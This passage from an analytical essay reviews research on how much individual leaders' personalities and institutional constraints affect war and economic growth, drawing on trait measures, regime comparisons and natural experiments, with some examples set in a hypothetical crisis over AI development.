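Kaarbo describes Leadership Trait Analysis as one of the dominant approaches to studying personality in foreign policy. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed it to score seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and belief in one's ability to control events. A researcher collects speeches or, preferably, unscripted interview answers, and counts the words that indicate each trait. Words such as "perhaps" raise a leader's score for conceptual complexity, the tendency to see nuance, and words such as "certainly" lower it. The researcher then compares the scores with those of other leaders.

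Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about conflict. It grew out of Nathan Leites's early-1950s work on Soviet leaders, and in 1969 Alexander George organised it around ten questions. Five are about the political world, such as whether it is basically hostile, and five are about the best way to act in it. Researchers now often answer them by classifying the leader's verbs by who is acting and whether the action is cooperative or hostile. In an invented example, a leader uses 200 verbs to describe what other countries do, 80 cooperative and 120 hostile. The score is (80 − 120) / 200 = −0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1, which suggests the leader sees politics as somewhat hostile. The same calculation for verbs about the leader's own side indicates a preferred strategy.

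Software can do this counting and gives the same score for the same text every time, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. It is much less certain that the scores describe the leader. Speechwriters choose many of the words, translators change them, and leaders speak to please an audience. High self-monitors would be especially hard to read, since they are by definition good at adjusting what they say. A leader who is already in a crisis will also use more hostile verbs, so an analyst has to predict that leader's actions using texts from before the crisis.

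Surveys of historians avoid some of these problems, and two of them give similar results. Of the seven presidents whom Yarhi-Milo could classify as high or low in self-monitoring, six fall on the same side in Harden's ranking of narcissism. Kennedy, Johnson and Bill Clinton are high on both traits, and Gerald Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush are low on both. The exception is Ronald Reagan, a high self-monitor with slightly below-average narcissism. This agreement slightly supports the measurements, but it may also arise because historians know how each presidency turned out. Even experts who try to describe Johnson as he was in 1958 may be influenced by what they know about Vietnam.

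### What the view predicts in advance

Critics can fairly say that a researcher with enough traits to choose from will always find one that explains a war. Kenneth Schultz, writing in Colgan and colleagues, notes that, based on existing studies, someone could attribute Johnson's escalation in Vietnam to his Southern upbringing, his belief in external threats, his military service with little combat, or his high self-monitoring. Harden ranks Johnson as the most narcissistic of the nineteen presidents, which adds another explanation.

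The best answer to this charge is to write down, before a leader takes office, predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If a candidate's past speeches and letters blame foreign threats on other countries' institutions, Saunders would expect appointments and budgets that favour rebuilding such countries, and an analyst could check for these before any crisis began. Yarhi-Milo would expect a dove who scores high on self-monitoring to use force over minor challenges that a low-scoring dove would let pass. Harden would expect a highly narcissistic leader to persist with a failing strategy even after advisers had reported the failure. Byman and Pollack also make a prediction that can be checked across countries, which is that leaders' personalities have more influence where power is concentrated.

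A leader's decisions are harder to predict when their traits favor different choices, as with a cautious narcissist or a hawk who cares little about image. Nobody has established how much weight to give each trait. Six traits that can each be high or low make 64 combinations, far more than the number of American presidents.

Schultz suggests that most researchers would do better to estimate each leader's average tendency towards conflict from what happened in office than to measure particular traits. That works well for studying the past. But a new leader has no record in office, so any forecast specific to that person has to rely on beliefs and traits that were visible before they took office.

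## The case that institutions decide how much a leader matters

A leader's beliefs and traits affect a crisis only if the leader can act on them. A vain prime minister may do little harm if his cabinet can vote him out, but he might start a war if his ministers owe him their jobs and fear him. On this view, a forecaster judging how much a leader matters should ask who can refuse the leader's orders, who passes on bad news, and who can remove the leader from office.

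In an invented example, a bold leader has a 2% chance of attacking a rival's AI project if other officials can block the attack and an 8% chance if they cannot. A cautious leader's chances are 1% and 2%. Replacing the bold leader with the cautious one lowers the risk by one percentage point where checks are strong and by six where they are weak, so how much the leader matters depends on the institutions. A review on War on the Rocks reports a similar pattern in research on leaders' backgrounds, with personal attributes often making more difference in autocracies than in democracies.

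### Dictators who answer to somebody

The best-known evidence comes from comparing dictatorships. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that powerful insiders can punish some dictators for a failed war, much as voters can punish a president. She sorted regimes by whether such insiders existed and whether they were civilians or soldiers.

| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
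|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine (e.g. the Soviet Union under Brezhnev) | Junta (e.g. Argentina in the early 1980s) |
| Insiders cannot punish the leader | Boss (e.g. Stalin) | Strongman (e.g. Idi Amin) |

Weeks classified each regime using country experts' answers to yes-or-no questions. Some concerned personalism, such as whether a person needed the leader's favour to reach high office and whether the leader personally controlled the security services. Others concerned military rule, such as whether officers held cabinet posts unrelated to defence. She then examined pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999 to see which regimes started militarised interstate disputes, controlling for factors such as relative power and alliances.

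Machines started disputes no more often than democracies did, while juntas, bosses and strongmen started them roughly twice as often. The base rate for any one pair of countries in a year is well under 1%, so the doubled rate is still low, but that is a large difference between governments that many people would simply call authoritarian.

Weeks argues that officers tend to see force as normal and effective, so a junta's insiders may not object to a war, whereas bosses and strongmen have no insiders who can stop them. She also argues that personalist regimes tend to bring violent and ambitious people to power. This matters for the conditional view because the doubling would then reflect both the weakness of the checks and the kind of person who rises where checks are weak. Her comparison can't measure how much each contributes.

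### The threat of a coup

Institutions also affect what leaders stand to lose. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), argue that leaders care about what will happen to them after they leave office. A prime minister who loses an election can usually retire safely, while a dictator who falls to a coup may face exile, prison or death. Leaders who face that danger have less to lose from a war and may gain from one, for example by sending officers they suspect of plotting to the front.

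Suppose, for example, that leaders value staying in power at 100, safe retirement at 60, and exile, prison or death at 0. For a dictator who sees a 50% chance of a coup, peace has an expected value of 50. War would cut the chance of a coup to 20% by sending the plotters away, but it carries a 30% chance of defeat, which would mean certain overthrow. The expected value of war is 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56, so the dictator fights.

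For a prime minister with a 50% chance of losing the next election, peace is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. If winning the same war would leave the election odds unchanged and losing it would mean certain electoral defeat, war is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, so the prime minister stays at peace. The example assumes nothing about either leader's character, so if the two traded places, they would trade policies too.

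The incentive to fight therefore comes from the position rather than the leader's idiosyncrasies, since any plausible replacement who inherited the same plotters would share it. A forecaster who learns that a coup has become more likely in a nuclear-armed state should raise the probability of a crisis, even without knowing anything about the leader's personality.

The argument also explains why leaders can gain privately from war, which can close Fearon's bargaining range. According to the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, Goemans's summary of the project, war does not necessarily hurt leaders even when it hurts their countries, which leaves room for explanations that do not treat the state as a single actor.

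The statistical evidence is much stronger for the theory's claim about regular removal from office than for its claim about forcible removal. Chiozza and Goemans estimated how a leader's risk of each affects the tendency to start a conflict. A higher risk of regular removal lowered that tendency by 2.10 units (95% interval 1.81 to 2.83), while a higher risk of forcible removal raised it by 0.41 (0.02 to 1.21). These units are not percentages. Leaders who expect to leave by the normal route avoid conflict, while the effect of a feared coup could be close to zero. The lower end of the second interval stayed just above zero under all five methods they used to fill gaps in their economic data.

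Their data on leaders' fates fit the idea of a gamble. After defeat in a war, a leader's risk of forcible removal was about sixteen times as high as usual, whether the economy was growing or shrinking. Leaders who had challenged another country had only about a quarter to a third of the usual risk. Fighting seems to protect a leader from a coup as long as the war does not end in defeat.

Chiozza and Goemans's method makes it hard to be sure that the position, and not the person, explains their result. Conflict and a leader's hold on power affect each other, so the method needs factors that directly affect only one of them. Chiozza and Goemans assumed that a leader's age and route to power influence conflict only by changing the risk of removal. Both assumptions are doubtful. McDermott's finding about older leaders suggests that age affects conflict directly, and people who seize power by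 force may be bolder than people who win elections. If they are, their character explains some of the effect credited to fear of a coup.

### How long the leader has ruled

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, studied militarised interstate disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders of every kind had similarly low chances of getting into a dispute. The chance then fell slightly over time for democratic leaders but rose for autocrats, most clearly in disputes that they started. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if fear of overthrow made dictators dangerous, because new and insecure dictators should then be the most worrying.

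Their explanation begins with the winning coalition, the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. If a leader has 100 to spend on rewards and needs ten supporters, each can get 10. If the leader needs a thousand, each can get only 0.1, and the money is better spent on things that benefit everyone. An autocrat needs few supporters, so each of them has a lot to lose by falling out of the coalition.

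A new autocrat's core supporters cannot be sure of their places, because the autocrat has not yet worked out whom to trust. Over the years the leader replaces those who turn out to be unreliable or disliked. Those who remain become more confident of future rewards and so more loyal. An established autocrat can therefore lose a war and stay in power. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait after about ten years in power and suffered a humiliating defeat, but he kept his office because his core supporters stood by him.

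In this model, an autocrat's personality matters more the longer the autocrat rules. Valenzuela Correa and Smith allow each leader to value a dispute more or less than the rest of society does. An autocrat who badly wants a particular territory has to hold back when new to power, but no longer has to ten years later. Some of this pattern may instead arise because autocrats who last a decade were more ruthless from the start than those who fell within two years.

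The two theories differ on which autocrats to worry about, but their evidence is easier to reconcile. Earlier work described by the University of Rochester also found that leaders tend to start conflicts when they are secure in office. The firmest result in Chiozza and Goemans is that the prospect of removal by regular means restrains leaders, and established autocrats don't face that prospect. Forecasters can be fairly confident that leaders who can't be voted out are more dangerous, but much less confident that an expected coup adds to the danger.

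Researchers have a similar disagreement about elected leaders in trouble. Chiozza and Goemans expect them to avoid war, while Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect some to gamble on one when they would probably lose office anyway. Menachem Begin's government bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's 1981 election, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest rival. The timing fits a gamble, but Begin may have ordered the attack for security reasons and might have done so in any year.

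### Advisers and bureaucracies

In a democracy, the day-to-day limits on a leader come mostly from other politicians and officials, because voters pay little attention to most foreign policy. Saunders makes this argument in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), which studies American decisions about war from the Cold War to Afghanistan. She concentrates on presidential advisers, members of Congress and military leaders. They know more than the public, and they can damage a president by resigning, leaking or criticising the policy. Presidents therefore bargain with them, offering concessions on other policies or a say in how a war is fought.

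Such bargaining does not always favour peace. A president with a reputation as a dove may need the support of hawkish insiders and may fight, or keep fighting, to get it. A hawkish president faces less suspicion of weakness and can get away with a poorly planned war. So stronger insiders make a president's own preferences matter less, but whether they lower the risk of war depends on what those insiders want.

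Insiders also control much of what a leader knows. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost uses data on national security institutions in many countries and case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to examine why leaders start conflicts that go badly for them. He finds that leaders judge their prospects better when diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers all take part in the discussion and can check each other's claims. Leaders do worse when each agency reports separately, because an agency can then slant its advice without a rival noticing. They do worst when they shut the agencies out.

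Many leaders still choose the worse arrangement because, Jost argues, officials who share information and meet regularly are also better able to act against the leader. A ruler who fears his own officials may accept bad advice in order to stay safe. The same fear that might give a leader a reason to fight, as in the argument about coups, would also leave him with a poor idea of the likely result.

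This kind of advice would matter unusually much in a crisis over AI. In the earlier example of a shift in power, state B would attack if an adviser guessed that the rival's chance of winning would rise to 70%, but not if a second agency could show why 65% was more realistic. Two leaders with the same temperament could make opposite decisions because only one of them had heard from the second agency.

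### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

If institutions determine how much leaders matter, leaders should matter more when institutions weaken. In *The Personalist Global Order* (2026), Seva Gunitsky and Semuhi Sinanoglu say they think institutions have weakened in three of the most powerful countries at once. They write that the most consequential decisions now "rest on the whims of men" who have got rid of anyone willing to refuse them. They expect the result to be more volatile than the Cold War.

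In Telling the Future's interview *Seva Gunitsky on the Personalist Global Order*, Gunitsky describes personalism as rule by a leader who strips the party, the army and the bureaucracy of independent influence and relies on a small circle chosen for loyalty. Not all autocracies are personalist. The Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev was autocratic but made many decisions collectively, and after Mao's death China's leaders designed their system to prevent one-man rule. Gunitsky says this is the first time since the 1930s that some of the most powerful countries have had personalist governments at the same time.

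Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2025), in *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us*, make a similar case about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They argue that leaders without domestic constraints can easily make and break deals. Their threats are also hard to believe, because nobody at home will punish them for backing down. Trump, for example, gave Vladimir Putin several ultimatums over a ceasefire in Ukraine, and Putin ignored them.

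In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack because it cannot trust its rising rival's promises, and a state that cannot tell a threat from a bluff may demand too much. An agreement to limit AI development would suffer from both problems. On this argument, personalist leaders could make war more likely even if they were all cautious, because other states would find it harder to trust their promises and judge their threats.

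The claim is difficult to test in all three countries with one measure. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, scores personalism year by year, using indicators such as the leader's control over appointments and the security forces. But its index covers only dictatorships, so it leaves out the United States, and its data stop in 2010, before Xi took power. Indices of executive constraints usually cover all three countries, but many look mainly at courts and legislatures, which did little to restrain China's leaders even when the party's senior figures did. A move from collective to one-man rule in Beijing might barely change China's score on such an index.

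The evidence varies by country and is strongest for Russia. CNAS's *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021) describes how Putin, after his election in 2000, removed the checks on his power from the legislature, the courts, the regions and civil society, and put loyalists in key posts. China has also moved a long way toward personalist rule. It abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

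The United States is the weakest fit for the definition of a personalist regime used here, in which one leader controls appointments and policy and no elite group can readily remove that leader. The Senate still confirms senior appointments, courts can block policies, and the Constitution limits presidents to two elected terms. Frantz and colleagues describe both Trump and Xi as "unchecked by domestic or institutional constraints", which overstates how unconstrained Trump is. Gunitsky says more carefully in Telling the Future that Trump still faces legal constraints but has sidelined career officials and surrounded himself with flatterers.

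That difference also limits how a forecaster can use Weeks's results. She compared dictatorships with each other and with democracies, and her data contain no separate category for democracies whose presidents have gathered unusual personal power. Her finding that personalist dictators start twice as many disputes does not justify doubling the estimated risk of an American attack.

### Leaders who change the institutions

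The most serious objection to the conditional view is that leaders partly shape institutions. Vladimir Putin removed checks on the Russian presidency, and some of them might have survived if someone else had won the 2000 election. If so, the weakness of Russian institutions is itself a result of who held office.

The answer to the replacement test therefore depends on when the replacement happens. In the example at the start of this section, the risk of an attack is 8% under a bold leader without checks. Suppose this leader dismantled the checks and a cautious one would have kept them. If the cautious leader had taken office at the beginning, the risk would now be 1%, so the bold leader is responsible for seven percentage points. If the cautious leader takes over today, with the checks already gone, the risk falls only to 2%, a difference of six points. A forecaster estimating next year's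 risk would use the second comparison, while a historian judging the bold leader's career would use the first.

A successor may not inherit all of the predecessor's freedom. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model implies that a new autocrat has to rebuild a loyal coalition and would be careful about foreign disputes in the meantime. A change of leader in Moscow or Beijing might therefore lower the risk for some years, even if the new leader were as aggressive as the old one.

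Danger can also produce personalism. Gunitsky points out in Telling the Future that Franklin Roosevelt's critics accused him of acting like a dictator, and he treats the growth of Roosevelt's personal power as a response to crisis. When institutions cannot cope, people tend to turn to one person who can decide. If so, personalism and conflict may be associated partly because threatened countries hand power to a single leader. For the same reason, a forecaster should not assume that the checks in place before an AI crisis will still work during it.

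### What restrains an American president

Formal checks on an American president are much weaker for the use of force than for most domestic policy. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop using them after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. In 2011 Barack Obama continued the air campaign in Libya past the 60-day deadline, arguing that it did not amount to "hostilities". A missile strike or cyberattack on a data centre could be over in an afternoon, before either deadline.

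Every president has these powers, so they are not evidence that the United States has become more personalist. But because of them, a high overall score for executive constraints is of little help in forecasting this kind of decision. A president who could not pass a budget without Congress could still attack another country's AI project. Individual leaders may matter more here than the contrast between democracies and autocracies suggests. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Seitz, with Lauren Sukin, 2026) likewise argues that individual leaders and public attitudes affect the credibility of nuclear deterrence, especially in democracies.

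The remaining restraint is the informal kind that Saunders and Jost describe, such as a defence secretary who threatens to resign, a general who explains why the plan would fail, or an intelligence chief who doubts the estimate. A president can weaken that restraint by appointing loyalists, without changing any law. To forecast an American strike, it may be more useful to know who holds those posts and whether they have ever told the president no than to know the country's score on an index of constraints.

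## What happens when leaders change by chance

Most of the evidence so far compares what happened under different leaders or kinds of leader. Harden found that more narcissistic presidents spent longer at war, and Weeks found that bosses and strongmen started more disputes. Neither finding shows what would have happened if someone else had held the same office in the same year, which is the question the replacement test is meant to answer. Some researchers have therefore looked for cases in which chance helped to decide who ruled, such as when an assassin missed or a king's first child was a girl.

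### Why leaders' records mislead

Countries do not choose leaders at random. Britain turned to Churchill in May 1940 because a war was already going badly, so the amount of fighting under him is weak evidence of his appetite for it. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a dispute breaks out in 10% of dangerous years and 2% of calm ones, whoever is in charge. If half of the hawks' years in office are dangerous but only a tenth of the doves' years are, disputes will break out in 6% of hawks' years and 2.8% of doves' years. Hawks will appear to double the risk even though they have no effect on it.

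Events also affect who stays in office. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are rarer when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. Leaders who last therefore tend to have better economic records than leaders who don't, even if none of them affected the economy. War creates the same problem, because leaders can lose office after a defeat.

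Even if countries chose their leaders at random, luck would mislead researchers, because wars are so rare that one leader's record is mostly chance. A cautious leader who runs a 2% risk of war each year has an 85% chance of avoiding war for eight years, while a reckless leader who runs a 6% risk has a 61% chance. Eight peaceful years are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the cautious leader, so they are weak evidence of caution.

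A leader effect is a measured difference in outcomes that researchers can attribute to who held office rather than to trend or chance. To find one, they need cases where leaders changed for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and they need to know how much outcomes would have varied anyway.

### Assassination attempts

Whether an assassin succeeds can depend on an inch. In 1981 a bullet stopped about an inch from Ronald Reagan's heart, and he survived. John F. Kennedy might also have survived in 1963 if the shots had gone slightly wide. His death put Lyndon Johnson in charge of the response to China's nuclear bomb.

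The economists Jones and Olken (2007) based *Hit or Miss?* on this kind of luck. They collected data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875. In 251 of these, which they call serious attempts, the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. Of the serious attempts, 59 killed the leader, and the other 192 serve as the control group.

Countries where an assassination attempt failed make a much better comparison than countries where nobody tried to kill the leader. Assassins tend to strike in troubled times, so trouble would probably have followed many of the killings anyway. Countries where the attempt failed were presumably troubled in much the same way, and they also went through the shock of an attack. If only luck decided which attempts succeeded, any later difference between the two groups came from the leader's death.

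Killing an autocrat made a lasting move towards democracy more likely. When a country was already in a moderate conflict, one that kills between 25 and 1,000 people a year, a successful assassination made the conflict 33 percentage points more likely to intensify than a failed one did. A leader's death may have shortened intense wars, but the evidence is weak. Jones and Olken found no significant effect on whether new wars started.

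The 33-point effect is large, but it must rest on a fraction of the 59 deaths, since most leaders were not fighting a moderate conflict when an assassin struck. It also combines the loss of a particular leader with the effects of a killing. An assassination can provoke revenge or a struggle over the succession, however ordinary the victim was, and an election or a retirement would not do the same. A forecaster who wants to know what would change if a different candidate won should therefore not borrow this number. (The killing that most people associate with the outbreak of a war, that of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, is a different kind of case, because he was heir to a throne and did not yet lead a country.)

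The lack of an effect on new wars is at most weak evidence for treating states as single actors, partly because there are so few events. Suppose that 5% of countries would start a new war in the period after a failed attempt, or about three for every 59 leaders. With groups of 59 and 192, the two rates could easily differ by up to about six percentage points by chance. If killing the leader doubled the risk, from 5% to 10%, a study of this size would usually miss it.

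The test also measures only an average change in one direction, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. If the death of a hawk lowers the risk of war by five points and the death of a dove raises it by five, a sample with equal numbers of each will show an average effect of zero, even though leaders matter a great deal. A fairer test would be to classify each victim and likely successor by their beliefs before looking at what followed.

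So this null result is some evidence that killing leaders does not reliably cause or prevent wars, but hardly any that Kennedy and Johnson would have made the same decisions.

### Deaths in office and economic growth

An earlier study by the same economists, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), avoids the problem of direction, although its main outcome is economic growth. Jones and Olken used 57 deaths of leaders from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000 to test whether growth then changed by an unusual amount, up or down. Heart disease was the most common cause of death, and the accidents included a drowning and a fall from a horse. Recent growth did not predict when leaders died, which supports the assumption that the timing was random.

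For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then compared the change with what was normal for that country. In a typical year, growth in these countries was about 6 percentage points away from its average. The difference between two five-year averages will therefore vary by chance alone, with a variance of 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4, or a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points.

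Around the leaders' deaths, the variance was 31% higher than this, or about 4.5 higher. The dead leader and the successor each account for half of the extra, about 2.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5. On this estimate, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. That is a big effect, since an economy that grows at 3.5% a year instead of 2% doubles in about 20 years instead of 35. The calculation assumes that successors are no more like their predecessors than any other leader. If they are more alike, the true effect is larger.

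Growth changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points after a leader's death, which is practically zero. A researcher who tested only whether growth rose or fell on average would have concluded that leaders made no difference. The assassination study used this kind of test for new wars and detected no effect, but it could have missed one in the same way.

The evidence for an effect on growth is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, the two main tests would give results this extreme about 2% and 6% of the time. Jones and Olken also pretended each leader had died five or six years earlier than he did, and found nothing unusual at those false dates.

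Almost all of the effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation above average raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Among 22 democratic leaders, growth changed no more than chance would predict. Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine autocratic regimes without political parties but could not detect one in the fifteen with parties. These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the view that leaders matter more when nobody can refuse their orders.

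The test may have found no effect in democracies because leaders there have little influence over growth, or because they have plenty but tend to use it in the same way as their successors. Jones and Olken point out that their test would find no effect in either case. When a democratic leader dies, a deputy or colleague from the same party often takes over, so the new leader is more likely to govern similarly. An election that brings in the opposition could change more.

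Jones and Olken also applied their test to armed conflict, which they scored from 0 for peace to 3 for a major conflict. They found no unusual change after leaders' deaths, either in all conflicts or in internal ones alone. This null result is more informative than the one in the assassination study, because the test can detect changes in either direction. But they warn that conflicts may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal an effect. Most countries are at peace in most years, so most of these deaths could provide little evidence about leaders' effect on war.

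### Separating leaders from luck

Sudden deaths of leaders are rare, and they can disrupt a country no matter who takes over. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler 2021) cites research showing that economic growth falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Berry and Fowler developed a method that uses every leader, including those who lost elections or retired, and compares the actual pattern of growth with patterns that chance could have produced.

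A small invented example illustrates the method. Leader A governs a country for two years, with growth of 5% and then 4%, and leader B governs it for one year, with growth of 1%.

The researcher first fits leader effects by giving each leader the average growth in that leader's years. Leader A gets 4.5% and leader B gets 1%. These averages account for 94% of the variation in growth over the three years.

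Next, the researcher shuffles the order of the leaders but keeps each term intact. B now gets the first year, when growth was 5%, and A gets the last two, when it averaged 2.5%. These averages account for only 48% of the variation, so the real order fits much better than the shuffled one.

In one country this means nothing, because there are only two possible orders and the real one would fit better half the time by luck. But in ten countries like this one, the real order would fit better in all ten by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Berry and Fowler apply the same reasoning to many countries at once. They shuffle the leaders 1,000 times and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one.

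Shuffling in blocks matters because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and anyone who happens to govern during a good run will look talented. The shuffled leaders also serve unbroken terms, so they have the same chance to benefit from a run. Berry and Fowler found that American mayors appeared to explain about 61% of the variation in local employment. When they assigned the mayors' terms at random, the figure was still about 61%, so there was no sign that the real mayors had any effect.

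The evidence of an effect was stronger for national leaders than for mayors. In data from 1876 to 2010, only 3 of the 1,000 shuffled orders fitted better than the real one. A leader one standard deviation above average added about 1.5 percentage points to growth, almost the same as in the study of deaths in office. Berry and Fowler describe this as about 24% of the variation in growth, but that figure seems to come from dividing the standard deviation of leader effects (1.5 points) by that of growth (6 points). The more usual comparison, between variances, would give only about 6%.

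They then split the countries by type of government.

| Type of government | Countries | Shuffled orders that fitted better | Effect on yearly growth of a leader one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocratic | 29 | 5.3% | about 2 points |
| Changed at least once | 89 | 0.6% | about 1.5 points |
| Always democratic | 35 | 50.6% | none detected |

In the democracies, the real order of leaders did no better than a typical shuffled one. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may choose good leaders more consistently, so their leaders would differ less. This resembles the selection argument for treating states as single actors. Even if so, it would not follow that a democracy could safely give power to someone picked at random.

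The method is also less able to detect leader effects in democracies with fixed terms, because it relies on differences in how long leaders serve. If two presidents each serve four years, swapping them leaves the same two blocks of years, so the fit does not change. The method assumes that leaders affect growth only while they are in office, so it attributes the delayed benefits of a reform to the next leader.

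Results for American governors suggest that leaders have more effect on what they control directly. Berry and Fowler found that governors had significant effects on state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not on income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed the results for public finance and crime, so the governors differed in more than party.

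National leaders also control the use of force more directly than they control the economy, so they could have a large effect on the use of force even in a country where they have no detectable effect on economic growth.

### How few individual leaders stand out

Evidence that leaders matter in general does not show which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 affected economic growth. Of the 646 who served at least three years and had complete data, only 44 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero.

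The obvious way to estimate a leader's effect on growth, averaging growth over their time in office, is less accurate than assuming that all leaders have the same effect. Easterly and Pennings tested both approaches on simulated economies in which they knew each leader's true effect. The average was typically wrong by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for assuming no differences between leaders. Their own method, the best available, pulls each estimate strongly towards that of a typical leader, a technique called shrinkage. Its typical error was only slightly better, at 1.3 points.

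Of the 44 leaders, Seretse Khama of Botswana, whom many people admire for his country's growth, has the largest positive effect. More surprisingly, Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon both appear among the worst, partly because the American economy grew slowly under them compared with Europe's.

Deng Xiaoping does not make the list. Jones and Olken use China as one of their most striking examples, since growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Easterly and Pennings cannot statistically distinguish Deng's effect from zero, because Chinese growth was very erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. They concede that their approach gives too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently and so raised growth under his successors too. Still, four years in office will be too short to measure the effect of almost any other leader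 this way, since Deng's 18 years were not enough.

Easterly and Pennings also find that leaders' effects on growth vary only slightly more in autocracies than in democracies. They estimate a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and countries in transition, and 1.04 in established democracies. The gap is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. Growth in autocracies also varies much more from year to year for other reasons, which makes a leader's effect harder to see. Leaders of democracies made up 27% of the sample but 36% of the leaders who stood out (16 of 44).

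This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, which found no effect in democracies. Part of the explanation is that Easterly and Pennings assume leaders matter and estimate how much, whereas the other studies test whether the data can rule out no effect. A modest effect in democracies would be consistent with all three. It seems safe to say that autocrats affect growth, but it is still unclear how much more they affect it than elected leaders do.

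The growth studies don't show how much leaders affect war, and that effect could be larger or smaller than their effect on growth. Growth is measured for every country every year, and it depends on millions of decisions that a leader influences only indirectly. Decisions to use force are rare, but the leader often makes them personally. War also depends on the opponent, who can attack even a peaceful leader or give in to an aggressive one. The growth studies do show that the effects of individual leaders are hard to detect even with a great deal of data, and there is far less data on war.

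### Queens, kings and their relatives

European monarchies offer a better chance to study war directly, because who ruled depended on accidents of birth and death. Dube and Harish (2020), in *Queens*, compared wars under queens and kings from the fifteenth to the twentieth centuries. A country might have been more willing to accept a queen in quiet times, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so Dube and Harish relied on two chance features of the previous monarch's family. A queen was less likely to take the throne if that monarch's first child was a boy, and more likely if the monarch had a sister.

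Suppose, as an invented example, that a queen takes the throne next in 30% of cases when the first child is a girl and in 10% when it is a boy. Suppose also that countries are at war in 42% of years after a first-born girl and 40% of years after a first-born boy. A first-born girl therefore raises the chance of a queen by 20 percentage points and the chance of war by 2. If the child's sex affects war only by changing who rules, replacing a king with a queen must raise the chance of war by 2 / 0.2 = 10 percentage points.

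Dube and Harish found that states led by queens engaged in war more than states led by kings, for reasons that differed with the queen's marital status. Rivals were more likely to attack single queens than single kings. Married queens were more likely than married kings to attack others. Dube and Harish attribute this to a division of labour, since married queens more often enlisted their husbands to help them rule.

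The weak point is the assumption that a first-born boy affects war only by changing who rules. A king without a son might also attract war because foreign rulers could dispute the succession. In 1740, for example, Frederick the Great invaded Silesia soon after Maria Theresa inherited the Habsburg lands, and her right to inherit was one of the issues in the war that followed.

Even if the assumption holds, the study does not show that women were more warlike, because part of the risk of war came from how other rulers saw a queen and part from how much help she had. Both count as leader effects because they depended on who held the throne. A forecaster who studies only a new president's temperament would overlook the possibility that rivals will test them.

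Personal ties between rulers also mattered. *A Network of Thrones* studies wars between European monarchies from 1495 to 1918 and looks at what happened when a relative of two rulers died for reasons unrelated to politics. Such a death weakened the family connection between the rulers but left both of them, their armies and their borders in place. Wars then became substantially more frequent and lasted longer. These results are hard to explain with a model that treats each state as a single actor, and they count against the view that only power and geography matter. The implications for modern leaders are less clear, since they are seldom related to each other.

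In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2020) studied rulers' ability. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they had information on 331 monarchs, of whom 120 were clearly capable, 124 clearly incapable and 87 neither. States did better under capable monarchs, but this alone proves little, because people may judge a monarch capable because they know the reign went well.

Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to estimate rulers' ability without relying on how their reigns turned out, because more inbred rulers tended to be less able. Heirs took the throne by birth, whatever their ability, and royal families had married their relatives for centuries. Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both came from the same ancestor. For the child of first cousins with no other shared ancestry, that chance is 1 in 16. Repeated marriages between relatives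 raised it, often in ways the families could not have calculated.

Using this measure, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability raised state performance by about 0.7 standard deviations, according to NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary of the research. Capable rulers also tended to expand their territory. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of European Monarchs on State Performance* (2025), adds that ability stopped affecting performance where a parliament checked the monarch's power. This is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that institutions determine how much a leader matters.

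But the outcomes, state performance and borders, are not the same as war. A monarch could gain land by marriage or inheritance, or by winning a war someone else had started. A very able ruler might fight less often because rivals were afraid to attack, or more often because victory was likely. The family ties in *A Network of Thrones* raise a further doubt, because royal marriages that produced inbred heirs also connected dynasties, and those connections could have affected wars and borders independently of the ruler's ability.

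### Close elections

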